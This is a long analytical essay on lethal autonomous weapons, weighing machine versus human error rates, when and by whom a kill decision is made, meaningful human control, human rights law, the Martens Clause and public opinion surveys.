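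He had evidence that soldiers' conduct could be better. In a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect. About a tenth admitted to mistreating civilians, for example by kicking someone or destroying property unnecessarily. But these figures are a poor baseline for comparing soldiers with machines, because much of this conduct happened in searches and at close quarters, where a loitering munition would not replace a soldier. A better baseline would be how often soldiers attack the wrong person or vehicle in the missions that machines are going to take over.

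Arkin designed a program he called an ethical governor. It sits between the part of the robot that proposes attacks and the weapon, and blocks any attack that its coded rules prohibit. If an attack is permissible and the robot's orders call for it, the governor looks for the weapon and firing position likely to do the least collateral damage. In one simulation, a drone detected enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery but did not fire because the cemetery was a protected site.

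As the simulation illustrated, software that applies a rule every time has an advantage over a tired lieutenant. But the simulation assumed that the people in the cemetery were fighters, and deciding that is usually the difficult part. If a governor receives the wrong identification, it will apply the rule correctly but to the wrong person. Arkin was more cautious than some who cite him, and supported a moratorium on these weapons until researchers could show that they perform at least as well as soldiers.

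Nobody has shown publicly how weapons that attack people or vehicles among civilians compare with human attackers. That would require comparing wrongful attacks by people and by machines on similar missions, and no armed force is known to have published such a comparison. The U.S. government's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), a statement to the group, cites the group's own agreed principle that new technologies can help to uphold international humanitarian law, but this principle only concerns what is possible. The long service of naval guns like the Phalanx is relevant but narrow evidence, because a missile flying at a warship looks nothing like a civilian vehicle.

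Better precision is not enough to protect civilians either. A guided bomb that lands within two metres of its aim point spares the people next door, but if the targeted house is full of refugees, it is more likely to kill them. Autonomy saves civilian lives only if the machine also identifies targets better or does not fire when the identification is uncertain.

Testing could in principle settle the matter, but it would be expensive. Suppose soldiers on a certain kind of mission wrongly attack 1 in every 1,000 civilian vehicles they meet. A weapon that is no better has at most about a 5 per cent chance of getting 3,000 encounters in a row right (0.999^3000). Testers who want 95 per cent confidence that the weapon is better therefore need about 3,000 independent encounters without an error, and more if it makes one.

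Even then, the result holds only for conditions like those of the test. An enemy who learns what the weapon is programmed to detect will disguise his lorries as ambulances, or put something that resembles a gun barrel on a school bus. Weather, smoke and unfamiliar streets can also cause errors that did not appear in the test. Soldiers make mistakes in new places too, but their mistakes tend to differ from one soldier to the next. If 500 munitions run the same software, and it misclassifies one model of ambulance as a troop carrier, all 500 have the fault and may attack several ambulances before anyone notices.

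Failures of this kind have occurred in mature systems. In March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet, killing its two crew, after the Patriot's computer classified the jet as an anti-radar missile. British investigators found that the computer's criteria for such missiles were too broad. The Patriot had been in service since the 1980s, and the fault became fatal when many friendly aircraft were flying.

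Hidden failures are a good reason to reject the claim that autonomous weapons in general already protect civilians better than people do. They do not refute Arkin's claim that machines could come to do so, or show that people are better at every task today. A weapon that homes in on a particular radar signal may already make fewer mistakes than a pilot searching for the same radar by eye. AI has also improved quickly enough that Amodei's judgement of early 2026 may not hold for long. The claim has to be tested for each weapon and the conditions in which an army means to use it.

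Governments that rely on existing law face a difficulty because armies seldom publish the results of their weapons tests and reviews. Directive 3000.09 requires the American military to carry out realistic tests, and states that have joined Additional Protocol I must review new weapons. Türkiye also said, according to the United Nations transcript, that nobody should read the GGE's report as requiring states to share source code or training data. A government whose citizens live near the fighting would have to take a foreign army's word that its weapon makes fewer mistakes than soldiers.

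## When the decision to kill is made, and by whom

People who demand that machines must not decide who lives and dies assume that machines make such decisions, which many military lawyers deny. These lawyers argue that the person who activates a weapon has decided to kill, and the weapon only carries out the decision, as a bullet does. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, argues that many uses of autonomous weapons can be lawful if people continue to make the critical decisions about when and how to use them. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* likewise holds that the commander ultimately decides whether to use the weapon in a particular operation.

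Opponents answer that this commander made a decision, but did not decide that this particular man should die at this place and time. That is why Article 36 asked for human control over individual attacks. Amoroso and Tamburrini trace this demand in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*.

### What the commander has decided

Both sides can be right. Suppose an employer announces that she will hire whoever scores highest on a test, and Anna gets the top score. The employer has decided to hire the top scorer, and she is responsible for hiring Anna. But she never considered Anna, and would have hired Ben just as readily if he had scored highest. The test settled who got the job without weighing any reasons.

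An autonomous weapon's software compares sensor readings with a profile, and the result determines who is killed. Whether to call this "deciding" is partly a choice of words, and not much depends on it. Someone who objects that no person considered the victim can agree that the machine decided nothing, because their objection is that no one made a decision about that victim.

The example also shows a limit to what the commander can claim to have decided. If a marking error puts Ben first, the employer hires someone she never decided to hire, even in general terms. Similarly, a commander who decides to kill enemy fighters has not decided to kill a shepherd whom the software mistakes for a fighter, though she may be to blame for his death.

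### The stages of a strike

How much the decision covers depends on what people know when they make it. Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition to search 10 square kilometres for two hours for armoured vehicles. The strike has eight stages:

1. Setting the mission. The commander decides to stop an enemy advance. She knows what she wants to achieve and roughly what forces the enemy has.
2. Writing the target profile. Engineers and analysts, perhaps years earlier, describe an armoured vehicle in terms that a sensor can measure. They do not know in which battle anyone will use the description.
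3. Choosing the area and duration. The commander's staff work from recent images, so they know what was there when the camera passed over.
4. Activation. An operator launches the munition. Nobody has to do anything more for it to kill.
5. Detection. The sensor picks out an object from the background, which settles a place and a time.
6. Selection. The software matches the object to the profile and, if several objects match, ranks them. Only now is there a particular victim.
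7. Engagement. The munition dives and explodes.
8. Abort. At any point between activation and the last moments of the dive, the software may break off the attack, or an operator may do so if the radio link works.

Sari treats target selection as a series of choices. When the operator launches the munition, Sari writes, there is "no specific entity to classify". He infers that nobody can yet finish the legal duty of verifying the target. He thinks a sufficiently capable machine may complete the check, so he does not conclude that the launch is unlawful.

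The same division has caused confusion among diplomats. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) reports that at the GGE's September 2025 session, some delegates used "identify" to mean writing the target profile and others used it to mean matching objects to that profile. The ICRC warned that under the first meaning, a weapon might count as autonomous only if it could set its own target profile, which many autonomous weapons cannot do.

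### Four weapons compared

Other weapons divide the stages differently. The table compares two versions of the loitering munition with a ship's missile defence, a drone that needs an operator to choose its target, and a mine.

| Weapon | What people settle | What stays open | Time from activation to strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's automatic missile defence | The kind of threat, the sector and when to switch on | Which missile, and when | Perhaps hours, but only seconds after a missile appears |
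| Drone whose software flies the last stretch | The individual vehicle | The exact point of impact | Under a minute after the software takes over |
| Munition searching for armoured vehicles | The type of vehicle, 10 square kilometres, two hours | Which vehicle, where and when, and who is inside | Up to two hours |
| Munition searching for armed people | What counts as armed, and the same area and time | Which person, and whether he is a fighter | Up to two hours |
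| Anti-personnel mine | The spot and the pressure that sets it off | Who steps on it, and when | Possibly decades |

The ship's crew do not know which missile their gun will shoot at, or whether one will come, but they know that almost anything flying straight at them at several hundred metres per second is an attack. The software is designed to detect nearly the same set of objects that the crew mean to shoot down, so it is fair to say that the crew decided to destroy whatever missile came. A missile also has nobody on board, so the complaint that no person considered the victim arises only if the gun fires at an aircraft.

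A drone operator picks out one vehicle on a screen. If the software takes control one kilometre from the vehicle and the drone flies at 30 metres per second, the operator's decision is about 33 seconds old at impact. A child could run up to the vehicle in that time, and if the enemy has jammed the link, nobody can stop the drone. This is dangerous, but a person still chose the vehicle. The software might also lose the vehicle and hit another, in which case it would have failed to carry out the operator's decision.

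Suppose that images taken just before the launch of the munition searching for vehicles show four enemy tanks in the area and no other armoured vehicles. In the first few minutes, the commander can fairly say that she decided to destroy one of those four. But a square of 10 square kilometres is only about 3.2 kilometres across, so a vehicle travelling at 30 kilometres an hour crosses it in just over six minutes. By the end of the second hour, all four tanks may have left and vehicles that were 60 kilometres away at launch may have arrived, one of which could be a peacekeepers' armoured car. At that point, the commander can say only that she decided to destroy whatever matched the profile.

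Someone can restart the clock by looking again. If an operator watches the area from a second drone and is able to recall the munition, letting it continue is a new decision based on new knowledge. What matters is therefore less the time since launch than the time since a person who knew the situation could last have stopped the attack. (Whether operators in fact look carefully is a separate problem.)

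A larger number of possible targets makes the commander's decision less personal, but not necessarily less informed. If only one tank is in reach, she has chosen that tank, even if the munition has to find it, whereas with 200 in reach she has not chosen any of them individually. But if she knows that all 200 belong to the enemy, she knows more about her eventual victims than a commander who has seen a single vehicle and cannot tell whose it is.

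A munition that searches for armed people leaves more undecided about who will be killed when the commander launches it. The commander means to kill enemy fighters, but the software looks for people holding something shaped like a rifle. A shepherd may carry a rifle to protect his flock, and a village policeman may carry one on duty. A fighter holding his rifle above his head to surrender also still matches that description, though he would not if he dropped it.

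The Harpy largely avoids this difficulty because, as Sari notes, it confirms a target by detecting a hostile radar's emission, the feature that defines this category of target. Fighters have no comparable defining feature, so the software has to rely on a substitute. A person on foot takes nearly 40 minutes to cross the area, so the area's population changes more slowly than its traffic. But while a tank will remain in the same category after two hours, a fighter can become a casualty and then a prisoner within ten minutes.

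When the munition is searching for vehicles, activation mainly leaves open which enemy vehicle it will hit, at least while the commander's information is current. When it is searching for armed people, activation also leaves open whether the victim will be an enemy fighter. In an area where fighters and civilians mix, the commander has not decided on everyone the munition might kill. In the desert case, she has decided to kill whichever enemy soldier it finds, but she has not chosen that soldier as an individual.

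### The anti-personnel mine

A soldier who buries a mine knows to within a metre where it will explode, which is far more than the commander knows about her munition, but he knows much less about whom it will kill. The mine's only target "profile" is pressure on the ground, which a farmer can trigger as easily as an enemy soldier. Unless it has a timer, the mine also has no time limit. One that still works after 20 years has been active for almost 90,000 times as long as the two-hour munition. By then the war may be over and the enemy army disbanded, so the mine may kill someone who fits no description the soldier had in mind.

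Hardly anyone says that a land mine decides to kill, yet its victim has the same complaint as a person killed by an autonomous munition, so the complaint does not depend on how intelligent the weapon is. Better software could even weaken the complaint by keeping the weapon from firing at people nobody meant to kill.

Sari accurately distinguishes a munition that searches from a mine that only reacts, but this difference can count morally for or against the munition. A weapon that compares what it finds with a profile may spare a farmer who would have set off a mine. It may also track down a soldier who would never have walked into a minefield. A mine cannot pursue anyone, and people who know about a minefield can often go around it.

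### Decisions spread over many people

So far the commander has stood for everyone on the human side, but real armed forces divide the work. The legal researcher Merel Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, drew on military exercises, targeting courses and conversations with more than fifty practitioners to describe how NATO does it. Before the process starts, the alliance's member states approve broad sets of targets, such as air defences or supply depots. Six phases follow:

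1. The force commander turns political aims into military tasks.
2. Staff develop individual targets, check the intelligence and the law, and rank the targets for approval.
3. Specialists match weapons to targets and estimate civilian harm.
4. The commander gives final approval and assigns the targets to units.
5. The units plan and carry out the attacks.
6. Analysts assess the results, which feed into the next round.

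Most debate about autonomous weapons concerns the fifth phase, when somebody uses a weapon. Ekelhof argues that the important work of selecting targets happens mainly in the second phase, before anyone launches a weapon. Analysing how an enemy's air defences or fuel supply fit together can take many months. She estimates that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 per cent of all targeting.

*Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post by Ekelhof on the ICRC's blog, describes an F-16 pilot who bombs a military compound on a night of heavy rain and cloud. Other people have already chosen the compound, checked that it is a lawful target and estimated the risk to civilians. The pilot flies within range and presses the release when the aircraft's computer suggests it, and satellite signals guide the bomb to its coordinates. The pilot probably never sees the compound and makes no legal analysis of it. If the decision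 to kill is made when someone pulls the trigger, this pilot hardly makes a decision, although nobody would call the aircraft autonomous.

Ekelhof concludes that control is spread over many people, and she doubts there is always one ultimate decision. Article 36 had said that pressing a "fire" button at a computer's prompting, without real awareness, is not human control in a substantive sense. Ekelhof replies that one should ask what the whole organisation controls. Just Security's *Defining Meaningful Human Control* argues that a pilot in air combat who fires at an aircraft too far away to see is still in control, even though the pilot relies entirely on sensors.

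Ekelhof is right that looking only at the trigger misses most of the human work. Her account shows that the operator need not be the one who decided on the target, but spreading a decision over many people does not help if none of them has made it. In the F-16 case, analysts studied this particular compound, lawyers reviewed it and a commander approved it, so the pilot completes a decision that others have made. In the case of the loitering munition, nobody in any of the six phases has studied the vehicle that it will hit.

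The F-16 case, like artillery, is a problem for those who want a decision about each victim, because the officers who approved the attack chose a compound and may not have known who was sleeping there.

Ekelhof leaves self-defence systems such as the Phalanx, a ship's gun, out of her analysis because no elaborate targeting process comes before their use. Her argument therefore cannot explain why so many people accept the Phalanx. The better explanation is that the crew can tell in advance, without months of analysis, that whatever the gun shoots at will be a threat.

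### Autonomy as a dividing line

The American law professor Chris Jenks (2016), in *False Rubicons, Moral Panic, & Conceptual Cul-De-Sacs*, thinks that autonomy is the wrong place to draw a line. He accuses the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots of causing a moral panic about future machines. He says its members' real concern is weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. But armed forces have long used such weapons, and the campaign could not say which it wanted to ban. The Oxford Faculty of Law's *Moral Panic and Conceptual Paradoxes*, an abstract for a talk on the same argument, reports that more than 30 militaries have used such weapons defensively against objects.

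The four examples support his view. Both the ship's gun and the munition hunting armed people select and engage targets by themselves, but the gun's crew have already made nearly all the important decisions, while the munition's commander has not. How much a person decides could even vary from one mission to the next with the same weapon. Sari describes the Spice 250, a guided bomb with automatic target recognition made by the Israeli company Rafael. In its standard use, the operator assigns a particular target to each bomb. Rafael says the user's policy and rules of engagement determine whether a bomb that cannot find its target may attack another, and the company has raised the possibility of adding automatic selection of a second target.

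The long service of ships' guns shows that a weapon can select targets without being objectionable, but it doesn't show that the munition hunting people is acceptable. A rule based on what people leave the weapon to decide would separate the two cases. Jenks's proposed moratorium on autonomous weapons designed primarily to kill people comes close to such a rule, since people are the targets whose status is hardest to settle in advance. But adopting it, like any rule limited to weapons that target people, would mean giving up the principle that a person must decide on each death.

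### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to explain what control requires when nobody is steering the machine. They start from the debate on free will, where some philosophers hold that people control their actions if the process that produces the actions responds to reasons and is their own. A phobia, for instance, takes away control because the person cannot act differently even when there is strong reason to. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to processes that include machines, and arrive at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

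The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. If those reasons or facts were different, its behaviour would have to change to match. A program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies shows how a system can fail this condition. It gave the right answers, but only because it was tracking the snow that appeared behind most of the wolves. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

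The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may justly hold that person responsible for those effects. This person need not be in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to steer when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his choice to drink.

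One can test whether the munition searching for armed people meets the tracking condition by changing one fact about the target. The commander's reason for attacking the man is that the man is an enemy who is still fighting. If the munition would also strike a shepherd carrying the same rifle, it is tracking rifles rather than fighters, and it fails the condition even on a day when everyone it kills happens to be a fighter.

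The commander can make up for some of this by sending the munition only where there are no shepherds or policemen. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven observe that designers can similarly keep a self-driving car under control by giving it a separate lane, away from the cyclists it cannot handle. The commander's precaution works only as long as no shepherds or policemen arrive, so a short mission over a small area helps to keep the weapon under control. But these limits would not enable the munition to recognise a soldier who surrenders with his rifle above his head.

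Tracing can fail even if everyone means well. Suppose the programmers know the munition responds to the shape of a rifle, but think deciding where to use it is the army's job. The commander accepts that she is responsible, but believes the munition can recognise fighters. No single person both understands the munition and accepts responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven regard this as a real responsibility gap. Proper training for the commander could close it, though they doubt that commanders can easily master everything involved, including how vulnerable the software is to tampering.

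They take a middle position on when the decision must be made. They argue that someone can be in control from a distance and through machinery, so they reject the view, which they attribute to Asaro among others, that a person must always decide close to the time of each attack. But they also think Roorda is too confident that NATO's existing procedures would keep any future weapon under control, since commanders may not understand a machine even when a procedure requires them to.

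An attack can meet both conditions and still be wrong. A commander who uses a weapon because she knows it cannot spare civilians satisfies both, and is plainly guilty. The conditions also do not require anyone to think about the victim. If a better munition did not fire on the shepherd or the surrendering soldier, and the commander understood exactly how it avoided doing so, it could meet both conditions while killing a man nobody had considered. Anyone who still objects to his death, as Asaro would, wants something other than control.

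## Human rights law, the Martens Clause and public opinion

A commander who controls her weapon and obeys IHL may still break another law. Critics of autonomous weapons usually point to the right to life in human rights law, or to the Martens Clause, a provision from 1899 that protects people in war where no treaty rule covers their case. If either requires a person to decide on each death, then the commander in the desert killed the soldier unlawfully.

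### The right to life in war

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, forbids states to deprive anyone of life "arbitrarily". The UN Human Rights Committee, the independent experts who monitor the treaty, wrote in General Comment 36 (2018) that the right to life still applies during armed conflict, including to the fighting itself. But the Committee added that lethal force consistent with IHL and other applicable international law is "in general, not arbitrary". IHL therefore determines most of what the right to life requires in combat, and it is hard to derive from that right a duty that IHL lacks. The soldier in the desert died in an attack that complied with IHL, so his death was probably not arbitrary under the Covenant.

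The words "in general" leave some room for exceptions. The committee was particularly worried about autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment". It concluded that states should not develop or use such weapons, in war or in peace, unless their use has been shown to conform with the right to life and other relevant international law.

The law professor Yuval Shany guided this text through the committee as its rapporteur. Shany (2024), in *To Use AI or Not to Use AI?*, calls it a moratorium and says the committee did not ask for an outright ban. He thinks future weapons might pass the test once there is enough evidence about how they perform and states have adequate safeguards for supervision and accountability. The UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record of the 3547th meeting* (2018) shows that Christof Heyns was also a member at the time. The committee therefore almost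 certainly knew the argument that killing by machine is inherently wrong, but it still chose a test that a weapon could pass.

The moratorium shifts the burden of proof. Under Additional Protocol I, states review whether a new weapon would be unlawful, whereas the committee wants autonomous weapons kept out of use until they are shown to be lawful. But the committee did not specify who has to be convinced, so a government could reply that its own secret review has already shown its weapons are lawful.

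The word "compassion" may matter more for the moral dispute, since IHL does not require soldiers to feel any. Shany believes the committee read into the right to life some humanitarian considerations that go beyond IHL. His examples of compassion include capturing an enemy whom the law would allow a soldier to kill, and using non-lethal weapons against child soldiers. He notes that designers could program a machine never to use lethal weapons against children, so some of what compassion achieves may not need a human.

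Shany also suggests a more direct argument. The committee describes the right to life as including a life with dignity, and one could argue that letting machines make life-and-death decisions is incompatible with that. He compares this with European Union data protection law, which gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions on significant matters. If a computer rejects a bank customer's loan application, the customer can often ask for a person to review it, and it seems odd that someone a computer is about to kill has no such right. But the European rule has exceptions, and Shany raises the argument without adopting it.

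### The African Commission's stricter wording

In 2015 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which monitors the African Charter, wrote in its General Comment 3 that any machine autonomy in selecting human targets "should be subject to meaningful human control". The paragraphs that Kebebew reproduces in *Africa, The AfCHPR on the interplay between human rights and IHL* make no exception for lawful targets. The commission also wanted states to consider new weapons technologies only if they strengthen the protection of the right to life of those affected. A weapon that reduced expected civilian deaths from ten to six might meet the second condition and still fail the first if it selected human targets without meaningful human control.

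This is the closest any of these texts comes to an independent requirement in war. However, the commission also wrote that IHL determines which killings in hostilities are arbitrary, and that its comment does not set new standards. If so, the demand for meaningful human control must already follow from existing law, but the commission did not explain how or define the phrase. The commander in the desert can recall her weapon and has limited its area and time of use, so she may well have meaningful human control already.

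In another paragraph, more clearly relevant to her case, the commission says that capturing a lawful target "best" ensures respect for the right to life when capture would achieve the army's aim. If a patrol could have captured the soldier without much risk, sending a munition that cannot take prisoners was a worse choice, as sending a shell would have been.

Neither comment is binding in the way a treaty is. The International Court of Justice said in 2010 that it should give "great weight" to the UN committee's interpretations but was not obliged to follow them. Sang (2021), in *International humanitarian law in the African Commission's General Comment No 3*, describes the African text as "authoritative normative guidance". Courts and governments would need a good reason to ignore either body, but a state does not break the law merely by disagreeing with one of them.

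There is also a dispute about whom the Covenant protects. The UN committee extends it to people abroad if a state's military activities affect their right to life in a direct and reasonably foreseeable way. While the committee was drafting this rule, France and Norway said the rule went further than the European Court of Human Rights had. The United States rejected any application abroad because it reads the Covenant as covering only people who are both in a state's territory and under its jurisdiction. On that reading, an American munition that kills a foreign soldier abroad cannot violate the Covenant.

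### What human rights law adds

Human rights law can contribute more before and after an attack than during it. The UN Human Rights Committee expects states, in general, to disclose their criteria for lethal attacks, including how they identify targets and whether they considered less harmful alternatives. For an autonomous weapon, this would seem to include some information about the target profile. Armies will resist disclosing it, because an enemy who knew the profile could exploit it.

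States must also investigate suspected violations. The African Commission regards a failure to investigate suspicious deaths and hold those responsible to account as a violation in itself. A state that cannot work out why its weapon fired would struggle to meet this duty, which is a good reason to require weapons to keep records.

Human rights law may also be stricter than IHL on discrimination. Human Rights Watch (2025) warned the UN's New York consultations that developers' biases could influence how a weapon selects people. The UN committee considers any killing based on discrimination, in law or in fact, to be arbitrary. A munition might, for example, mistake 1 in 200 civilian men for armed fighters, but 1 in 50 of those who wear the long robes of a particular ethnic group. IHL does not treat every honest mistake as a violation, but an army that knew about the difference and kept using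 the munition would find it much harder to defend itself under human rights law.

Some of the campaigners' human rights arguments apply to only a few of the weapons. In a longer analysis, Human Rights Watch argues that developing AI-based autonomous weapons would probably require mass surveillance, and so violate the right to privacy. That is plausible for software trained to recognise people by their faces or behaviour, but not for the Harpy, which needs a library of radar signals instead.

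### Policing and border control

In war, a person's status as a combatant is usually enough to make him a lawful target, so a soldier may shoot an enemy soldier who is asleep. Outside war, the use of force depends on whether the person is a danger to someone now, so a police officer may not shoot a sleeping murderer. Under the African Commission's comment, police may use force only to stop an imminent threat, and may kill intentionally only when this is strictly unavoidable to protect life.

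These rules make it much harder to decide in advance to use force. A commander can decide at launch to attack enemy tanks, because a tank is a military target before anyone finds it. But a police chief cannot decide in the morning to shoot whoever turns out to be dangerous, because the threat that would justify shooting has not happened yet and may end a second after it starts, for example if a man with a knife drops it. Someone or something has to judge the threat on the spot, and the African Commission insists that a person do so. It wrote that where police use advanced technology, officers "must remain personally in control of the actual delivery or release of force".

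That is almost the rule Costa Rica wants, but it applies to law enforcement. The commission also holds that IHL governs only force that is part of an armed conflict. An army may therefore have to follow IHL when it attacks an enemy column and the policing rules when it faces a riot later that day, even if it has the same drones available.

Policing rules normally apply to border guards, since somebody who climbs a fence at night usually threatens nobody's life. East Germany mounted devices on its border fence that fired automatically when a person disturbed a wire. In *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany* (2001), the European Court of Human Rights condemned the "automatic and indiscriminate effect" of these devices and of the border mines, as well as the orders under which human guards shot people who tried to escape. The court considered the policy worse because of the automation, but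 shooting unarmed people for leaving the country was unlawful whether a guard or a device fired.

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, took a similarly strict view of policing on 13 November 2026, three days before the CCW's review conference. According to Blick's *Volker Türk*, he said that it would always be unlawful for machines to use force in policing, whether or not the weapon was lethal, because they cannot continually assess whether force is necessary in a given situation or whether less harmful means are available.

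Türk also said that no machine should ever be able to decide "whether a human being survives or dies" (Anews, *UN rights chief urges binding treaty on autonomous weapons before too late*, 2026). He asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on any whose functions and effects humans cannot fully understand, predict, explain or control.

He also made a less familiar legal argument, that states must protect their own populations' right to life and so must limit the spread of weapons that armed groups and criminals could use. In Common Dreams' *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'*, he calls a ban on developing or deploying anti-personnel autonomous weapons "the most effective way" to do this. The argument is legally attractive because it relies on a duty that states already accept. But like Costa Rica's worries about drug traffickers,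 it would support a ban even if there were nothing wrong with a machine deciding to kill.

Türk does not seem to think that existing law fully establishes the principle of human control. In June he told the Human Rights Council that states "must update legal frameworks to require human control", according to TAG24's *UN rights head warns against use of robot weapons*. His office can press governments to do this but has no power to change the law itself. In Geneva, Panama and Bangladesh wanted the GGE's text to leave room for human rights law, while Israel objected to bringing in obligations from other legal regimes.

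### The Martens Clause

In 1899 delegates at the Hague Peace Conference could not agree on whether civilians who took up arms against an occupying army were lawful fighters. Fyodor Martens, a Russian diplomat and lawyer, proposed a compromise. Until states had a more complete code of the laws of war, people in cases the treaty did not cover would still be protected by international law drawn from established custom, "the laws of humanity" and "the requirements of the public conscience".

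States have repeated the clause ever since, with small changes. The modern versions in Article 1 of Additional Protocol I and the preamble to the CCW refer to "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Both protect combatants as well as civilians, so the clause could protect the soldier in the desert if campaigners interpret it correctly.

Lawyers disagree about the legal effect of the Martens Clause. The most cautious use it to interpret ambiguous rules, preferring the more humane meaning. Article 57 doesn't specify who must cancel an unlawful attack, so someone taking this approach might conclude that an operator should be able to cancel one even if the weapon's software can too.

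Others read the clause as filling gaps. Customary rules such as distinction still apply to a new weapon that no treaty covers, so armies may not use it as they please. The International Court of Justice relied on the clause in this way in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, citing it as confirmation that humanitarian law applies to them.

On the most ambitious of the three readings of the Martens Clause, a weapon can be unlawful because it offends humanity or the public conscience, even if it breaks no treaty or customary rule. Only this reading could turn the moral objection to autonomous weapons directly into a legal prohibition.

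Court decisions give little support to the idea that the Martens Clause makes humanity and public conscience separate sources of law. The Italian jurist Antonio Cassese surveyed the decisions in "The Martens Clause: Half a Loaf or Simply Pie in the Sky?" (2000) and found no court that had treated them that way. The nuclear weapons case was a good opportunity to do so, because campaigners had collected millions of signed declarations of public conscience and few weapons are more frightening. The judges found that using nuclear weapons would generally be contrary to the law of armed conflict, but they could not decide whether it would be unlawful for a state whose survival was at stake.

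### Whether the clause forbids autonomous weapons

Human Rights Watch developed the case for a prohibition in "Heed the Call" (2018), a report with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. The report argued that the Martens Clause applies to fully autonomous weapons because no treaty deals specifically with them. It argued that these weapons would violate the principles of humanity because they have no compassion, cannot make ethical judgements and cannot respect the value of the lives they take. It also argued that they would violate the dictates of public conscience, citing opinion polls and the objections of governments, scientists and religious leaders.

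Michael Schmitt answered an earlier version of this argument in his 2013 reply to the organisation. He wrote that the clause is a failsafe that applies only where treaties have no rule. Many treaty rules now govern weapons, and they apply to new weapons too. He thought it unlikely that a weapon could satisfy all of them and still be unlawful under the clause.

Schmitt and Human Rights Watch disagree about what counts as a gap. For Schmitt, the general rules on attack cover the desert case because they determine whom the commander may attack and with what precautions. For Human Rights Watch, those rules leave open whether a machine may select the victim. Schmitt's answer is better as a general approach. If every new technology created a gap until states wrote a treaty about it, the Martens Clause would have applied to the first guided missile and the first armed helicopter. But he is too hasty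 if he assumes that states settled this question when they wrote the existing rules, because the diplomats who negotiated Additional Protocol I in the 1970s were hardly thinking of munitions that search for people by themselves.

Even if there is a gap, the clause does not specify what should fill it. The principle of humanity might support requiring a human decision, or it might support using whichever weapon kills fewer civilians. Someone who thinks the autonomous policy with six expected deaths is more humane than the human-approved one with ten can appeal to the same principle as Human Rights Watch.

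The history of blinding lasers suggests a more realistic role for the clause. In the early 1990s several armies were developing lasers that could permanently blind enemy soldiers. Existing law did not clearly forbid them, since blinding a soldier is arguably less cruel than killing him. Many people still found the idea abhorrent, and in 1995 the CCW's parties adopted a protocol that banned lasers specifically designed to blind. Public conscience helped produce the ban, but the legal prohibition came from the protocol. Campaigners appear to accept that they need a similar protocol for autonomous weapons. In November 2026 Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots asked for one with "legally binding prohibitions", a request that would be less urgent if the Martens Clause already prohibited these weapons.

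### What the public thinks

The polling company Ipsos carried out the largest surveys on autonomous weapons, working for the campaign against them. For the most extensive one, *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021), it surveyed 20,505 adults in 28 countries online between November 2020 and January 2021. On average, 61 per cent opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons, 21 per cent supported it and 17 per cent had no opinion. The figures had barely changed since late 2018. In January 2017, opposition was 56 per cent, according to *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use* (2019).

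Opposition extended to countries with advanced weapons. Stop Killer Robots reports majorities against autonomous weapons in Russia (58 per cent), the United Kingdom (56), the United States (55), China (53) and Israel (53). According to The Defense Post's *Opposition to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Remains Strong*, India was the only one of the 28 countries in which opponents did not outnumber supporters. India's result matters for any claim about world opinion because an average of countries gives Hungary, with fewer than 10 million people, as much weight as India, with about 1.4 billion.

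In 2018, 66 per cent of those who opposed the weapons worried that they would "cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill", according to Amnesty International USA. Since 61 per cent of respondents opposed the weapons, this is about 40 per cent of everyone surveyed, though summaries sometimes apply the 66 per cent to all respondents. The surveys do not show that most of the public holds the moral principle. Human Rights Watch (2021) reports that in the later survey 53 per cent gave lack of accountability as a reason for their opposition and 42 per cent gave technical failure. Better rules and better machines might satisfy some of these people.

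The answers also depend on what is asked. In October 2019 the polling company YouGov asked people in ten European countries whether their country should "work towards an international ban", according to Human Rights Watch (2019). Swissinfo's *Poll* reports that only 13 per cent said no and 14 per cent did not know or would not answer, which leaves about 73 per cent in favour. In the Netherlands 80 per cent supported a ban, but about a year later only 59 per cent of Dutch respondents to Ipsos opposed using the weapons. Opinion may have shifted in between, but a ban is also more attractive because it would bind the enemy too.

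Neither question gave respondents a reason to want the weapons. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, who later spoke for the Pentagon on Directive 3000.09, tested the effect of giving them one in "Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate" (2016). In two experiments, he gave groups of Americans different descriptions of the circumstances. People were significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons if they read that other countries or armed groups were developing them, and much more willing to use them when this would protect American troops. Horowitz concluded that opposition depends on context, and that nobody should make confident claims about public conscience from questions asked without that context.

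His result shows that many respondents were not applying an absolute rule, but it does not show that their original opposition was insincere. People who oppose torture may also waver when an interviewer describes a ticking bomb, and many would say that moral rules exist for such moments.

Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka came closer to testing whether the public sees human control as an independent requirement in "Algorithmic Aversion?" (2024). Their survey experiment with a large sample of Americans examined three possible sources of opposition to autonomous weapons: that they cause accidents, that nobody can be held responsible when things go wrong, and that automated killing is undignified. Attitudes depended strongly on whether people believed the weapons made more errors than systems with human operators. The researchers found only limited evidence that people who worried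 about dignity were more likely to oppose the weapons. Sufficiently accurate weapons could therefore remove what seems to be the main objection for much of the American public.

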